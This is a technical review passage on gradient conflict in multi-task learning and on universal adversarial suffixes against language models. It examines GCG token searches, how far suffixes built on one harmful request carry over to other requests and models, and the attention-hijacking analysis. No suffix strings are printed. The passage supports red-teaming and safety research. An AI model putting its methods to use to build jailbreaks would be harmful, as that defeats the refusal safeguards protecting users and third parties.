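At 200 examples, the standard deviation across tasks was 0.11, so the estimate was much worse for some tasks than for others.

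These figures are somewhat inflated because the samples were part of the reference set. Even if all the individual gradients were perpendicular and equally long, the average gradient of a 200-example sample would have a cosine of √(200/1,000), or about 0.45, with the average of all 1,000. Comparing the samples with a fresh set of 1,000 examples would be a harder test. The figures also come from weight gradients in one model, so attack gradients may need more or fewer examples.

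Sampling error biases the cosines between topics toward zero. If each topic's estimated gradient has a cosine of 0.85 with the true one and the errors are unrelated, a true cosine of 0.5 between two topics will appear as about 0.36. A small sample can therefore make both conflict and agreement look weaker than they are.

Averaging has the opposite effect when a tester mistakes agreement between averages for agreement between individual inputs. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove that if individual gradients have coherence α, averages of k randomly chosen gradients have coherence

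kα / (1 + (k − 1)α).

If individual gradients have equal length and a pairwise cosine of α = 0.01, the mean gradients of two separate batches of k = 200 inputs have a cosine of about 0.67. Large batches can therefore appear to agree strongly even when the individual gradients are nearly perpendicular. Mean cosines for topics, batches and single inputs are comparable only if the tester accounts for the number of gradients in each average.

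The number of pairs can also make the results look more precise than they are. One hundred prompts produce 4,950 cosines, but these are not independent observations, since one unusual prompt affects 99 of them. To estimate the uncertainty, a tester should repeatedly resample the prompts and recompute the statistics.

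## Whether gradient conflict predicts anything in multi-task learning

Even a well-measured cosine is only useful if it predicts something a tester wants to know. Researchers have studied gradient conflict most in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, using mostly the same weights. Compared with separate training, joint training can make the network better at a task or worse at it (negative transfer). If gradient conflict is a good diagnostic, it should help predict which will happen.

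Whether gradient conflict predicts anything is a separate question from whether removing it improves the network. Two tasks might compete for the same weights, and their gradients might reveal it, even if no training method can end the competition. Most of the experiments test whether removing conflict helps, but someone looking for shared weaknesses needs to know what the conflict predicts.

### When conflict should do harm

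According to the theory behind PCGrad, training should slow down severely only when three conditions hold at once: the gradients conflict (their cosine is negative), their lengths differ greatly, and the combined loss has high curvature along the combined gradient. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) lists these conditions.

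The gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1), used earlier to compare aggregation rules, show what curvature adds. Suppose they now belong to two training losses, which the network lowers by stepping against their mean, ḡ = (1, 0.5). A step of size η changes each loss by approximately

−η (gᵢ · ḡ) + ½ η² h ‖ḡ‖²,

where h is the loss's curvature along ḡ. With η = 0.1 and no curvature, the first loss falls by 0.3 and the second rises by 0.05, so the average improves. With h = 20 for both losses, the second term adds 0.125 to each. The first loss then falls by 0.175, the second rises by 0.175, and the average does not improve at all.

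Halving the step restores progress, because the first loss then falls by about 0.12 and the second rises by only 0.06. A better step size can therefore remove much of the harm without changing the conflict between the gradients, so a fair test of any conflict-resolving method must also tune the step size for the methods it is compared with.

Yu and colleagues also proved that, for two tasks, PCGrad's update lowers the loss more than the ordinary update if the conflict is strong enough. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) point out in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* that this condition may not hold at every step of training.

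### Conflict as a clue to how tasks are related

*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, 2026) makes the best case for treating gradient conflicts as signals to interpret. Zhang and Cheng tested this on networks that predict several properties of a molecule. For each pair of properties, they computed the cosine between the two tasks' weight gradients and compared it with the correlation between the measured properties.

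One of the seven datasets, SIDER, records 27 kinds of side effect for 1,427 drugs. Drugs with cardiac side effects tend to have vascular ones too, and the gradients for these two tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.128, among the highest in the dataset. Across all pairs of tasks in SIDER, the cosine similarities had a correlation of 0.94 with the known relations between tasks. In the other six datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.61 to 0.92.

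These results are less surprising than they look, because a network tends to make similar errors on two tasks that use the same molecules and have similar labels, and similar errors produce similar gradients. Anyone who has the labels can also compute the correlation between the two tasks' labels without training a network.

Predicting the benefit of joint training is a harder test. Zhang and Cheng trained a separate network on each of the 12 toxicity tests in Tox21 and on each of the 66 possible pairs. The cosine correlated with the benefit of joint training at 0.71 and so accounted for about half of the variation in it. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and 78% of them benefited. Pairs with a cosine below 0.02 lost 1.8% on average, although 31% of them benefited.

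However, this evidence is more about agreement than conflict. In the toxicity datasets, 97% of task pairs had positive cosines, so the useful information was in how strongly the gradients agreed, and counting only negative cosines would have missed nearly all of it.

The cosines also depend on how the network represents a molecule. Three kinds of network that learn their own representations produced similar patterns of cosines, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.81 between them. Their correlations with a network that uses fixed chemical fingerprints were only 0.38 to 0.46. This dependence is a problem for a chemist who wants to know how the properties themselves are related, but it matters less to a red-teamer, who wants to describe one particular model.

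### Do the tasks need to share inputs?

Zhang and Cheng attach a condition to their method. The two tasks must share inputs, and they recommend that at least 40% of the molecules measured for either task be measured for both. When they lowered this overlap by splitting the molecules at random, the correlation between the cosines and the known relations fell:

| Overlap | 100% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
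|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

They also argue that gradients from disjoint inputs carry no information about how tasks are related. If this were true in general, it would be a serious problem for red-teaming, because two different prompts are always disjoint inputs.

Their proof sketch argues that, for fixed weights, gradients computed on separate random samples are statistically independent, so any similarity between them must come from differences between the samples. But only the sampling noise is independent. Each sample gives a noisy estimate of a task's average gradient over the whole distribution, and the two tasks' averages can point the same way or in opposite directions.

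Call these averages μ_A and μ_B. If the tasks use separate samples from the same distribution, the expected dot product of the two estimates is exactly μ_A · μ_B. If they use the same n inputs, it is

μ_A · μ_B + (1/n) E[(a(x) − μ_A) · (b(x) − μ_B)],

where a(x) and b(x) are the two tasks' gradients for a single input x. The additional term measures whether the gradients vary together from one input to the next. Shared inputs therefore provide extra information, but the first term is available without them.

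A small example shows how informative the first term can be. A model predicts w · x, where x consists of two independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Its loss is half the squared error, and its weights start at (0, 0). If the correct answer for task A is always the first number, the average gradient is (−1, 0). If task B follows the same rule, its average gradient is also (−1, 0), and if its answers have the opposite sign, the average gradient is (1, 0). With enough data, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients is therefore close to 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, even if the tasks share no inputs.

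The overlap experiment does not settle the matter either, because this kind of experiment cannot test the claim about disjoint inputs. Zhang and Cheng could calculate the known relation between two properties only from molecules measured for both, so with no overlap they would have no benchmark. The benchmark also became less reliable as the overlap fell, and they attribute half of the decline in the correlation to that. The detailed results do not match the text's description of the experiment. They list 66 task pairs and start at a correlation of 0.79, but according to the text the experiment used SIDER, which has 351 pairs and a correlation of 0.94.

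Another of their datasets, covering 21 kinases (a family of enzymes), complicates the threshold. The average overlap was about 20%, but the cosines still had a correlation of 0.67 with the known relations. Zhang and Cheng attribute the correlation to the pairs with high overlap, since overlap ranged from 5% to 60%. This is plausible, but it means that a low average overlap does not rule out a useful signal.

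Two other studies found a signal in gradient conflict even when the tasks shared no inputs. Royer and colleagues trained networks on DomainNet, which covers 345 kinds of object in six styles, with separate images for each style. One style, quickdraw, was an outlier both in how often its gradients conflicted with those of the other styles and in how joint training affected performance. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, trained a language model on separate collections of text in six languages and found that the cosines between gradients followed how closely the languages are related. The gradients for English and German, for example, aligned closely.

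These patterns are relevant to red-teaming even if, as Zhang and Cheng could object, they reflect differences between the inputs. That objection is fair when comparing tasks, but in red-teaming the attacker's goal is typically the same for every prompt, and we want to know how the inputs are related.

A version of their warning still applies, because prompts on two topics may also differ in length, wording or format, and a low cosine similarity between their gradients does not show which difference caused it. A tester can separate these effects by writing prompts on each topic in each format.

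### Removing conflict seldom helps

In 2022 two groups tested whether methods that remove gradient conflict produce better networks, and found little benefit. This is evidence against conflict being the main cause of negative transfer.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They chose this pair because they expected such different languages to interfere a lot. Models trained with fixed weights, which gave French between 10% and 90% of the training examples, traced a trade-off curve on which a lower loss in one language meant a higher loss in the other. Models trained with PCGrad, MGDA and three other specialized methods all ended up on the same curve, at points that some fixed weighting could also reach. In most runs, the specialized methods hardly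 changed each language's weight during training.

Xin and colleagues also replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had about 610,000 training examples against 41 million for French. A fixed 30–70 split gave the best test results on both languages. The specialized methods weighted the languages almost equally, and their models generalized significantly worse.

Xin and colleagues blame poorly tuned baselines for the improvements that earlier papers reported. Researchers often try only a few learning rates, each ten times the last. A slight shift in such a grid changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. An ordinary method can therefore look inferior because the grid missed its best learning rate, and repeating the experiment with new seeds would not reveal the mistake.

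Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without tuning the weights. They gave all tasks equal weight and added standard safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping training early. None of the specialized methods consistently beat this approach in image classification or reinforcement learning. They suggest that the specialized methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which would explain why standard safeguards that need less computation do just as well.

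In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) reran a toy problem that Liu and colleagues (2021) had used to show the advantage of CAGrad, and found that the advantage depended on the learning rate and the optimizer. With the Adam optimizer and the original learning rate of 0.001, CAGrad always reached the best solution within 57,700 steps, while equal weighting sometimes failed. At higher learning rates, equal weighting was slightly faster. It needed at most 9,015 steps at 0.01 and 709 at 0.1, compared with 11,239 and 802 for CAGrad. With plain gradient descent, equal weighting failed at every learning rate.

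The specialized methods, PCGrad and CAGrad, substantially reduced accuracy on DomainNet. With the smallest network, Royer and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 42.8% for both, compared with 46.8% for equal weights and 48.0% for fixed weights found by an automated search. They note that both methods were designed for several tasks on the same inputs, while DomainNet has one task and several kinds of input. A set of prompts under attack is more like DomainNet. On CelebA, where one network recognizes many attributes in the same photographs of faces, the reported averages for all methods were within about 0.2 percentage points of one another.

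All this is strong evidence that correcting gradient conflict doesn't help, but only weak evidence that conflict fails to predict competition between tasks. The trade-off curve shows that French and Chinese did compete. A low cosine between their gradients might have predicted this, but Xin and colleagues did not compare the shape of the curve with the cosines.

### Does the amount of conflict predict the outcome?

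Royer and colleagues tested the diagnosis more directly by recording the share of conflicting gradient pairs in each epoch of training. A high share usually went with poor performance, as it did early in training, but a low share did not reliably indicate a good network. Conflict also often increased toward the end of training while the loss continued to fall, without harming the final network. One would expect this increase near a minimum of the average loss, where the gradients must nearly cancel.

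On Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes with several labels per image, changing the learning rate also made the share of conflicts vary about 27 times as much as changing the network's width did, even though network size clearly affects whether joint training helps. For some pairs of DomainNet styles, joint training was worse than separate training in small networks and better in large ones. A good diagnostic should have reflected that reversal, but the pattern of conflicts changed little with network size.

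*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) separated the effect of gradient conflict on training from its effect on the finished network. The researchers divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into 20 tasks with separate images, such as telling kinds of fish apart. They trained three target tasks with various randomly chosen partners and measured the cosine between each target task's gradient and the combined gradient.

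When cosines were lower, the loss rose more sharply around the solution and the gradients varied more between examples. Researchers have linked both properties to poor generalization. But the cosine had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For the fish task, the partners that produced the lowest cosine also produced the highest accuracy.

The number of tasks, which varied from 2 to 20, could explain part of this. If K tasks have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the cosine between any one of them and their sum is 1/√K. It is 0.71 with 2 tasks and 0.22 with 20, although no two gradients conflict in either case. Adding tasks also adds training images, which may improve accuracy. The low cosine for fish may therefore reflect the number of tasks trained alongside it more than conflict with them. Comparing task sets of the same size would be more informative.

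Mueller and colleagues (2024) also found that, within a few epochs, jointly and separately trained networks with the same training loss already differed in accuracy on new images. The difference often lasted until the end of training. Because it appeared so early, an increase in conflict late in training cannot explain it.

Differences in method may explain why Zhang and Cheng found a correlation of 0.71 while these other studies had negative results. Zhang and Cheng compared pairs of tasks on the same molecules and used the value of the cosine. Royer and colleagues counted negative cosines over time, and Mueller and colleagues (2024) compared one task with a mixture of up to 20. Zhang and Cheng's comparison is the cleanest of the three, but it uses a single dataset of 12 tasks.

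### Conflict between tasks and conflict between samples

Researchers usually look for conflict between tasks, but gradients from different examples of one task can conflict too. Elich and colleagues compared the two kinds of conflict during training by computing cosines between the gradients of different tasks on one image, and between the gradients of one task on different images.

On Cityscapes, where the network labels the objects in a street scene and estimates their distance, the cosines between the gradients of different tasks varied no more than those between the gradients of different images. On CelebA, they mostly varied more. Across all the datasets, Elich and colleagues found no consistent evidence that conflicting gradients are a problem specific to multi-task learning. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough, since one set of cosines is measured across tasks and the other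 across images.

Gradient lengths gave a clearer result, differing more between tasks than between images in every setting. Li and colleagues also improved training by using length instead of direction. Their method adjusts how many examples each task contributes according to the size and variability of its gradients, and raised the average accuracy of a billion-parameter language model by 7.1% on later tests.

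Li and colleagues ignored direction because they found little conflict. In their multilingual model, the cosines between languages started high, declined during training and seldom fell below −0.1. In a second model, trained on six kinds of English text, the cosines were mostly positive. PCGrad performed about as well as ordinary training because it had little conflict to correct. A cosine of −0.05 is still a conflict by the strict definition, however, so weak conflict may have been frequent. These results also come from training on ordinary text, whereas attacks are designed to find unusual behavior.

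The comparison by Elich and colleagues suggests that testers need to measure conflict within topics as a baseline for conflict between them. If 30% of prompt pairs from two different topics conflict, and 30% of pairs within each topic do too, the conflict does not suggest that the topics have different weaknesses. Networks also learn single tasks very well despite conflict between images, so conflict between inputs does not prevent a solution that works for most of them.

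### What carries over to attacks

The multi-task results concern weight gradients. Two inputs can have perpendicular weight gradients even when their attack gradients point the same way, as in the linear classifier, so none of the correlations above can replace a measurement on attacks. The lessons that carry over are mostly mistakes to avoid, such as counting negative cosines without a baseline or comparing groups of different sizes.

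Joint training can improve on separate training because what the network learns from one task can help with another. A shared attack, by contrast, can at best match attacks of the same size fitted to each input, so a tester wants to know how much success the attacker loses by using one attack for every input.

This may make conflict more informative for attacks than for training. Mueller and colleagues (2024) found that conflict was related to how well training went but not to how well the network generalized. In the image experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, universal perturbations built from enough images worked almost as well on new images. In such cases nearly all the difficulty is in the search, where conflict had measurable effects. The multi-task experiments don't show whether those effects predict the success of the finished attack.

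Experiments with rephrased prompts are closer to a red-teamer's situation. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared weight gradients for different phrasings of the same examples in a language model with about a billion parameters. The mean cosine was 0.54, as mentioned earlier, and the most dissimilar pair of phrasings had a cosine of 0.29, so there was no conflict by the usual definition. The phrasings also shared their correct answers, which may explain part of the similarity between their gradients.

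Sadrieh nevertheless describes the gradients as interfering, because at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights. But this number depends on how many phrasings are compared. If gradient entries behave like normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, two phrasings disagree in sign on a third of the weights. With three phrasings, at least two disagree on half of the weights, and with five, on two thirds. The datasets in the experiment had about five phrasings on average, so 57% is no more disagreement than we would expect from a cosine of about 0.5.

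The average of the phrasings' gradients was about 20% shorter than the individual gradients, which Sadrieh reports as a separate sign of interference. The identity for averaged gradients gives nearly the same shortening for five gradients of equal length with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.54, since √(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.54) is about 0.80. The sign conflicts and the shortening therefore add little evidence beyond the cosine.

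Sadrieh then tried training methods that remove the disagreement. For each weight, they keep only the gradients from phrasings that agree with the majority direction, measured by total gradient size. In two small models, this roughly halved how much the score on an example varied with its phrasing. It gave no such advantage in two larger models, although the one whose gradients Sadrieh measured had almost the same mean cosine, 0.55, and slightly more sign conflict. Sadrieh attributes the failure to training the larger models by adjusting small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. The methods' results differed despite nearly identical measurements of conflict, so the measurements alone could not have predicted when the methods would work.

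### Written critiques in place of gradients

Some methods improve a prompt without any numerical gradient. A language model reads the prompt's errors and writes a critique, which another model uses to revise the prompt. Researchers call such critiques textual gradients, but they have no length or angle, so nobody can compute a cosine between them. The same problem arises in red-teaming when an attacker model learns from written feedback.

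Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, looked for something like conflict in this setting. They optimized the instructions of a language model that rates summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. In some versions, each criterion had its own critique, and in others one critique covered all four. Another language model scored each critique from 1 to 10 for how closely it focused on a single criterion.

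The average focus was 9.0 for separate critiques and 3.7 for joint ones. With a different family of models, the averages were 8.78 and 4.25. The models that revised the prompts followed both kinds of critique closely, so the quality of the critiques probably limited the improvement more than any failure to follow them. There were only three runs of each version, all on one dataset.

A critique can lose focus without its suggestions conflicting. A critique that addresses exactly one criterion scores 10 on the scale, so a critique of all four must score lower even if its suggestions are compatible. Similarly, the mean of four perpendicular numerical gradients of equal length has a cosine of only 0.5 with each of them, although none of them conflict.

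Darshan and Divekar found a second problem after the optimization. When they took the best instruction for each of the four criteria from the separate runs and put them all in one prompt, the correlation with human ratings was 0.220. It had been 0.305 when each criterion had its own prompt, and 0.284 with the original generic prompt. They suggest that long instructions drew attention away from short ones, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction had only about four. For a red-teamer, this is a warning that changes that work individually may fail in combination, even when specific feedback produced them.

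The focus score was also a poor predictor. With the second family of models, two versions of the method differed only in whether the critiques were separate or joint. Joint critiques had about half the focus score of separate ones, but both versions improved the correlation with human ratings by 0.039.

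## How far attacks on language models carry over to other requests

Unlike written critiques, searches for adversarial suffixes have gradients, but they can't follow them the way an image attack does. An image attack can make a pixel slightly brighter. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a suffix search can only replace one token with another.

### Ranking replacements

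A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position in the suffix. Replacing token a with token b at that position changes the loss by approximately

(e_b − e_a) · g,

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, trace this kind of estimate to work by Ebrahimi and colleagues in 2018. The search uses the estimates to draw up a shortlist of replacements. It then runs the model on candidates from the shortlist and keeps the one with the best actual loss, as *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) explains for the greedy coordinate gradient method, or GCG. Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023, and most of the experiments below use it.

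GCG uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another. The estimate is accurate for small changes in the embedding, but the embeddings of two tokens can be far apart. Cardoso and colleagues call it an "operative assumption" of GCG that the gradient predicts the effect of a whole replacement.

A small example shows what can go wrong when the assumption fails. Suppose the gradients for two inputs are identical, so that every replacement has the same estimated effect on both:

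| Replacement | Estimated gain on either input | Actual gain on input 1 | Actual gain on input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The cosine between the two gradients is 1, yet replacements A and B each help on one input and hurt on the other. Only C helps on both, and a shortlist of two would leave it out. The cosine between the two columns of actual gains is −0.5, so the inputs conflict over the replacements available to the search.

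Agreement between token gradients is a weaker guide to shared weaknesses than agreement between pixel gradients, because an image attack can take steps small enough for the gradients to be accurate, while a text attack has to swap whole tokens. Conflict between token gradients is also a weaker guide. When two image gradients conflict, a small step between them can still raise both losses, but a text attack may have no token in that direction. Conversely, a distant token may raise both losses even though the gradients are opposed, as a long step near a curved boundary can.

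### Adding up the requests

To build one suffix for several requests, the search maximizes the average loss across them. Outside red-teaming, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the same objective to find one string that steers a model's behavior on a set of training prompts, then tests the string on new ones.

One long gradient can dominate the combined gradient here too, but in a token search the combined gradient only determines which replacements reach the shortlist. The search then chooses among them by their actual losses, so an input has a large influence if its loss changes a lot, regardless of the length of its gradient. Replacing the mean with PCGrad or MGDA would change the shortlist but not how the search chooses from it. Gradient conflict should therefore affect a suffix less than a pixel pattern.

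Researchers have used the sum to find out what a model relies on. Wallace and colleagues built their triggers this way and found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another exploit biases in their training data. The triggers also showed that reading-comprehension models rely heavily on the words next to the answer. Wallace and colleagues found and explained these shared weaknesses without comparing any gradients.

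### Suffixes built on a single request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested whether a suffix needs the gradients of many requests to work on many requests. If it does, a suffix built on one request should work on few others. They collected 1,200 suffixes, each built on a single harmful request, for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They appended every suffix to each of 741 harmful requests and had a classifier grade the responses. A suffix's universality score is the share of those requests on which it succeeded.

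Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests (about 15), and the strongest worked on 20–60%. The strongest suffixes therefore show a shared weakness, even though each was built using only one request.

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran 300 searches and took the rest of their 1,200 suffixes from intermediate steps of those searches, aiming for a varied collection. The suffixes are therefore not independent results, and the distribution of their scores describes the collection rather than what a typical search produces. A smaller experiment, which gives a better idea of typical results, ran separate searches on ten requests, repeated them with three random seeds, and scored the resulting suffixes on other requests. The average universality score was 11% for Gemma2, 2% for Llama 3.1 and 35% for Qwen2.5.

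On Qwen2.5, a suffix optimized for one request worked on about a third of the other requests on average. The low score for Llama 3.1 is harder to interpret, because the average would be low whether the model's weaknesses are mostly specific to individual requests or the search failed to find good suffixes.

Universality scores also depend on the mix of requests. Of the 741 requests, 520 came from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and 221 from StrongReject, which was designed to be harder. Suppose a suffix works on 40% of the AdvBench requests and 5% of the StrongReject requests. Its overall score would be about 30%, but with equal numbers from each collection it would be 22.5%.

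The shared target output, which can explain cosines, can explain these scores only in part. A universality score counts responses that a classifier judged harmful, and a model can begin a response the way the attacker wanted and still refuse. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the beginning of the response themselves, so that the suffix no longer had to produce it, most GCG suffixes still raised the success rate above that of a meaningless suffix.

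### When a borrowed suffix beats a fitted one

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, built one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and tested every suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, suffixes succeeded 34% of the time on the requests they were built for, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of all the requests (an earlier abstract of the paper gives 92%). On Llama-3, the corresponding figures were 2% and 18%.

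In principle, a shared attack can never do better on average than the best fitted ones, but these fitted suffixes were not the best possible. Huang and colleagues argue that the search ends far from the optimum, and when they repeated it with different random seeds, the share of requests on which a suffix worked varied significantly. Cardoso and colleagues had the same problem in a task that was not an attack, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2. Their parallel searches often ended with very different losses.

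On Llama-2, the suffixes fitted to individual requests succeeded on 17 of the 50 requests, and the best shared suffix succeeded on 44. For at least 27 requests, then, the fitted suffix failed but one built for a different request succeeded. A tester who ran only the fitted attacks would have found no working attack on those 27, which complicates sorting requests into shared and local weaknesses. With token searches, a failed fitted attack is therefore poor evidence that an input is safe. Fitted attacks on images succeed so often that they give a fair idea of which inputs are vulnerable at all.

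The 88% may be partly luck, because Huang and colleagues chose the best suffix by its results on the same 50 requests that they used to report its success rate. If 50 suffixes all had a true success rate of 75%, each rate measured on 50 requests would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the highest of 50 independent measurements would be around 88%. The true rate of the chosen suffix could thus be more than ten points lower than the reported one. The inflation is probably smaller in practice, because the suffixes differed in strength and much of the best one's lead was presumably real. It is too small to account for the difference between 34% and 88%. Testing the chosen suffix on new requests would show how large the inflation is.

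The request used to build a suffix may also affect how strong the suffix is. Over ten runs with different seeds, Huang and colleagues found a significant difference between the five requests that produced the most universal suffixes and the five that produced the least universal ones. However, comparing the top and bottom of a ranking will show some difference by chance unless the ranking comes from separate runs.

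### Ten requests at equal cost

Building a suffix on ten requests at once takes about as much computation as building ten suffixes on one request each. Ben-Tov and colleagues used this to make a fair comparison. In each run they built one suffix on ten requests together and ten suffixes on the same requests separately, then counted how many of the ten had a higher universality score than the combined one. They did this three times for each model:

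| Model | Average score of single-request suffixes | Runs in which at least one of them beat the ten-request suffix | Share of single-request suffixes that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 11% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2% | 2 of 3 | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 35% | 3 of 3 | 33.6% |

Combining the requests appeared to help only on Gemma2, but the comparison favored the single-request suffixes because it set the best of ten against one combined-request suffix. If all eleven suffixes in a run were equally good on average, a single-request suffix would score highest 10 times out of 11, and would do so in all three runs about 75% of the time. The results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are therefore roughly what we would see if combining the requests made no difference.

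We would also see these results if optimizing over ten requests helped a little. On both models, about a third of the single-request suffixes beat the ten-request suffix. If they were equally good, we would expect about half to beat it. If each single-request suffix had an independent one-in-three chance of winning, at least one of ten would win 98% of the time. So the ten-request suffix may well have been better than a typical single-request suffix but still lost to the best one. With three runs per model, we can't tell a small advantage from none.

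The Gemma2 result is more informative. If the suffixes were equally good, the ten-request suffix would have had a 1 in 1,331 chance of beating the other ten in all three runs, so combining the requests almost certainly helped.

Choosing the best of ten suffixes inflates the score, as it does for the Llama-2 figure, because chance differences between requests make the winner look better than it is. The inflation is small here, since a score of 11% measured on several hundred requests has a standard error of little more than one percentage point. Searches also vary so much that the best of ten suffixes is often much stronger than the average one, and it stays stronger on new requests.

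Whether a tester should correct for the second effect depends on the claim being tested. Someone who wants to know whether combining requests improves a search should compare either the averages or the best of ten from each method. The number of failed attempts doesn't matter when testing whether a model has a shared weakness, as long as the final score comes from requests that weren't used to choose the suffix. Choosing among ten suffixes by scoring each on 741 requests also takes 7,410 responses, which the equal budget leaves out because it counts only the search.

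### What this means for combining gradients

On all three models, suffixes built on one request worked on others. A search on one request has only one per-input gradient at each step, so it involves no agreement or conflict between gradients. A tester can therefore find a shared weakness in a language model without aggregating gradients, though aggregation can produce a more effective suffix, as it did on Gemma2.

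Gradient agreement may still explain why suffixes optimized on a single request work on others. If the gradients agree, a search that follows one of them makes progress on all. But the gradients may also have little in common, and the search may find a widely effective suffix for some other reason. None of these experiments measured the cosines between requests' gradients, so both explanations remain possible. A tester could separate them by computing the cosines between one request's gradient and those of many others during a single-request search, then checking whether the suffix works on the requests whose gradients agreed most.

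Even without such a study, the universality score of single-request suffixes is useful because it directly measures how much progress on one request carries over to the rest, over a whole search instead of one small step. It also avoids several problems with gradient cosines, such as the forced conflict at the best shared attack and the noise in gradients close to zero. Its main drawback is that a low score can come from a weak search.

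### Do suffixes work best on similar requests?

If a model had separate weaknesses for separate topics, a suffix built on one request should work mainly on similar requests. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this on four open models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They built 10,000 suffixes per model, using 100 random seeds for each of 100 harmful requests from ten categories. Then they tried to predict whether a suffix would work on another request from how similar that request was to the one the suffix was built on.

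Similarity predicted success only weakly, explaining at most 4.8% of the variation in any model and almost none in Vicuna. The relationship was strongest in Qwen2.5, with similarity measured from the model's own activations. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity nearly doubled the odds of success there, which would raise a success rate of 2% to a little under 4%. The relationship was weaker in every case when similarity was measured by a separate text model.

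The particular request and suffix mattered much more. When Ball and colleagues let each request and each suffix have its own general level of success, the explained variation rose to between 61% and 79%. Their charts show this as bands. Some requests are vulnerable to many suffixes, some suffixes work on many requests, and some suffixes fail on their own request but work on others. If the weaknesses were local, each suffix would work on its own request and a few neighboring requests.

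Grouping requests by topic may therefore be the wrong way to look for gradient agreement. A tester who averages gradients by topic assumes that weaknesses follow subject matter, and these results give little support to that assumption. However, all 100 requests were harmful and short, so they may have been too alike for similarity to matter much. Similarity might matter more in a sample that also included, for example, requests for private data and questions that invite factual errors.

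The bands also make the universality score harder to interpret. Two suffixes that each work on 30% of requests may work on the same easy 30% or on two different sets. In the first case, the score reflects the requests as much as the suffixes. Publishing which suffix worked on which request, along with each suffix's average, would let readers distinguish the two cases.

### Transfer between models

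*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) tested 13 open models to see whether suffixes built on one model work on others, and found that transfer was inconsistent. Models trained on preferences between responses were extremely hard to attack this way, much harder than models trained only to imitate good responses.

Transfer between models can also be asymmetric. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than the other way round. They describe Llama 3.2 as the better aligned of the two, so a suffix strong enough for it may also be strong enough for a weaker model. Alternatively, Qwen2.5 may be vulnerable to suffixes of almost any origin, since it was also the model on which suffixes carried over most readily from one request to another. Comparing how well Llama 3.2's suffixes and Qwen2.5's own work on Qwen2.5 would help to decide between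 these explanations. Suffixes built on Qwen2.5 succeeded so rarely on Llama 3.2 that the statistical analysis found no significant predictors.

Huang and colleagues report less reassuring results. Choosing the best of 50 suffixes raised the transfer rate from 22% to 82% on Mistral-v0.2 and from 50% to 94% on Vicuna. On Llama-2 and Llama-3 the rate rose but stayed fairly low. These results conflict with the 13-model study less than they seem to, because an attack can transfer poorly on average while one suffix in fifty transfers well. More importantly, Huang and colleagues picked the best suffix separately for each pair of models by its success on the target, so the target's own responses helped select the attack. The result shows that the target is vulnerable to some suffix built on another model, but it overstates how well someone could predict which suffix from the first model alone.

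Preference training does not rule out a shared weakness within one model either. Llama-2 was trained on human feedback, yet one suffix found by a search on Llama-2 itself worked on 88% of requests. A suffix found on another model may fail because the target lacks the weakness, or because the target has a similar weakness that needs a different string. Only a new search on the target can rule out the second possibility.

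All these experiments used open models with at most about 14 billion parameters, mostly released in 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems.

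## What widely effective attacks have in common inside the model

A suffix that works on 40% of requests may cause the same internal failure each time or several different ones. The success rate doesn't distinguish these cases, and gradient angles can mislead because gradients may agree when the failures differ or conflict when the failure is the same. Checking which components fail inside the model would give better evidence. If the same component fails on every request where the attack works, the weakness has a shared cause.

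### What attention passes between tokens

In a language model, each token in the prompt has its own activation, which the model updates layer by layer. Most of the computation in a layer handles one token at a time, but attention adds information from earlier tokens to the activation of a later one.

In a suffix attack, the prompt contains the request, then the suffix, then a few fixed template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the activation of the last template token. The suffix can therefore affect that word only through the template tokens.

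Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of what attention brings to the last template token comes from the suffix. At a given layer, let y be the whole vector that attention adds there, and let s be the part of y that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance score is

D = (s · y) / ‖y‖².

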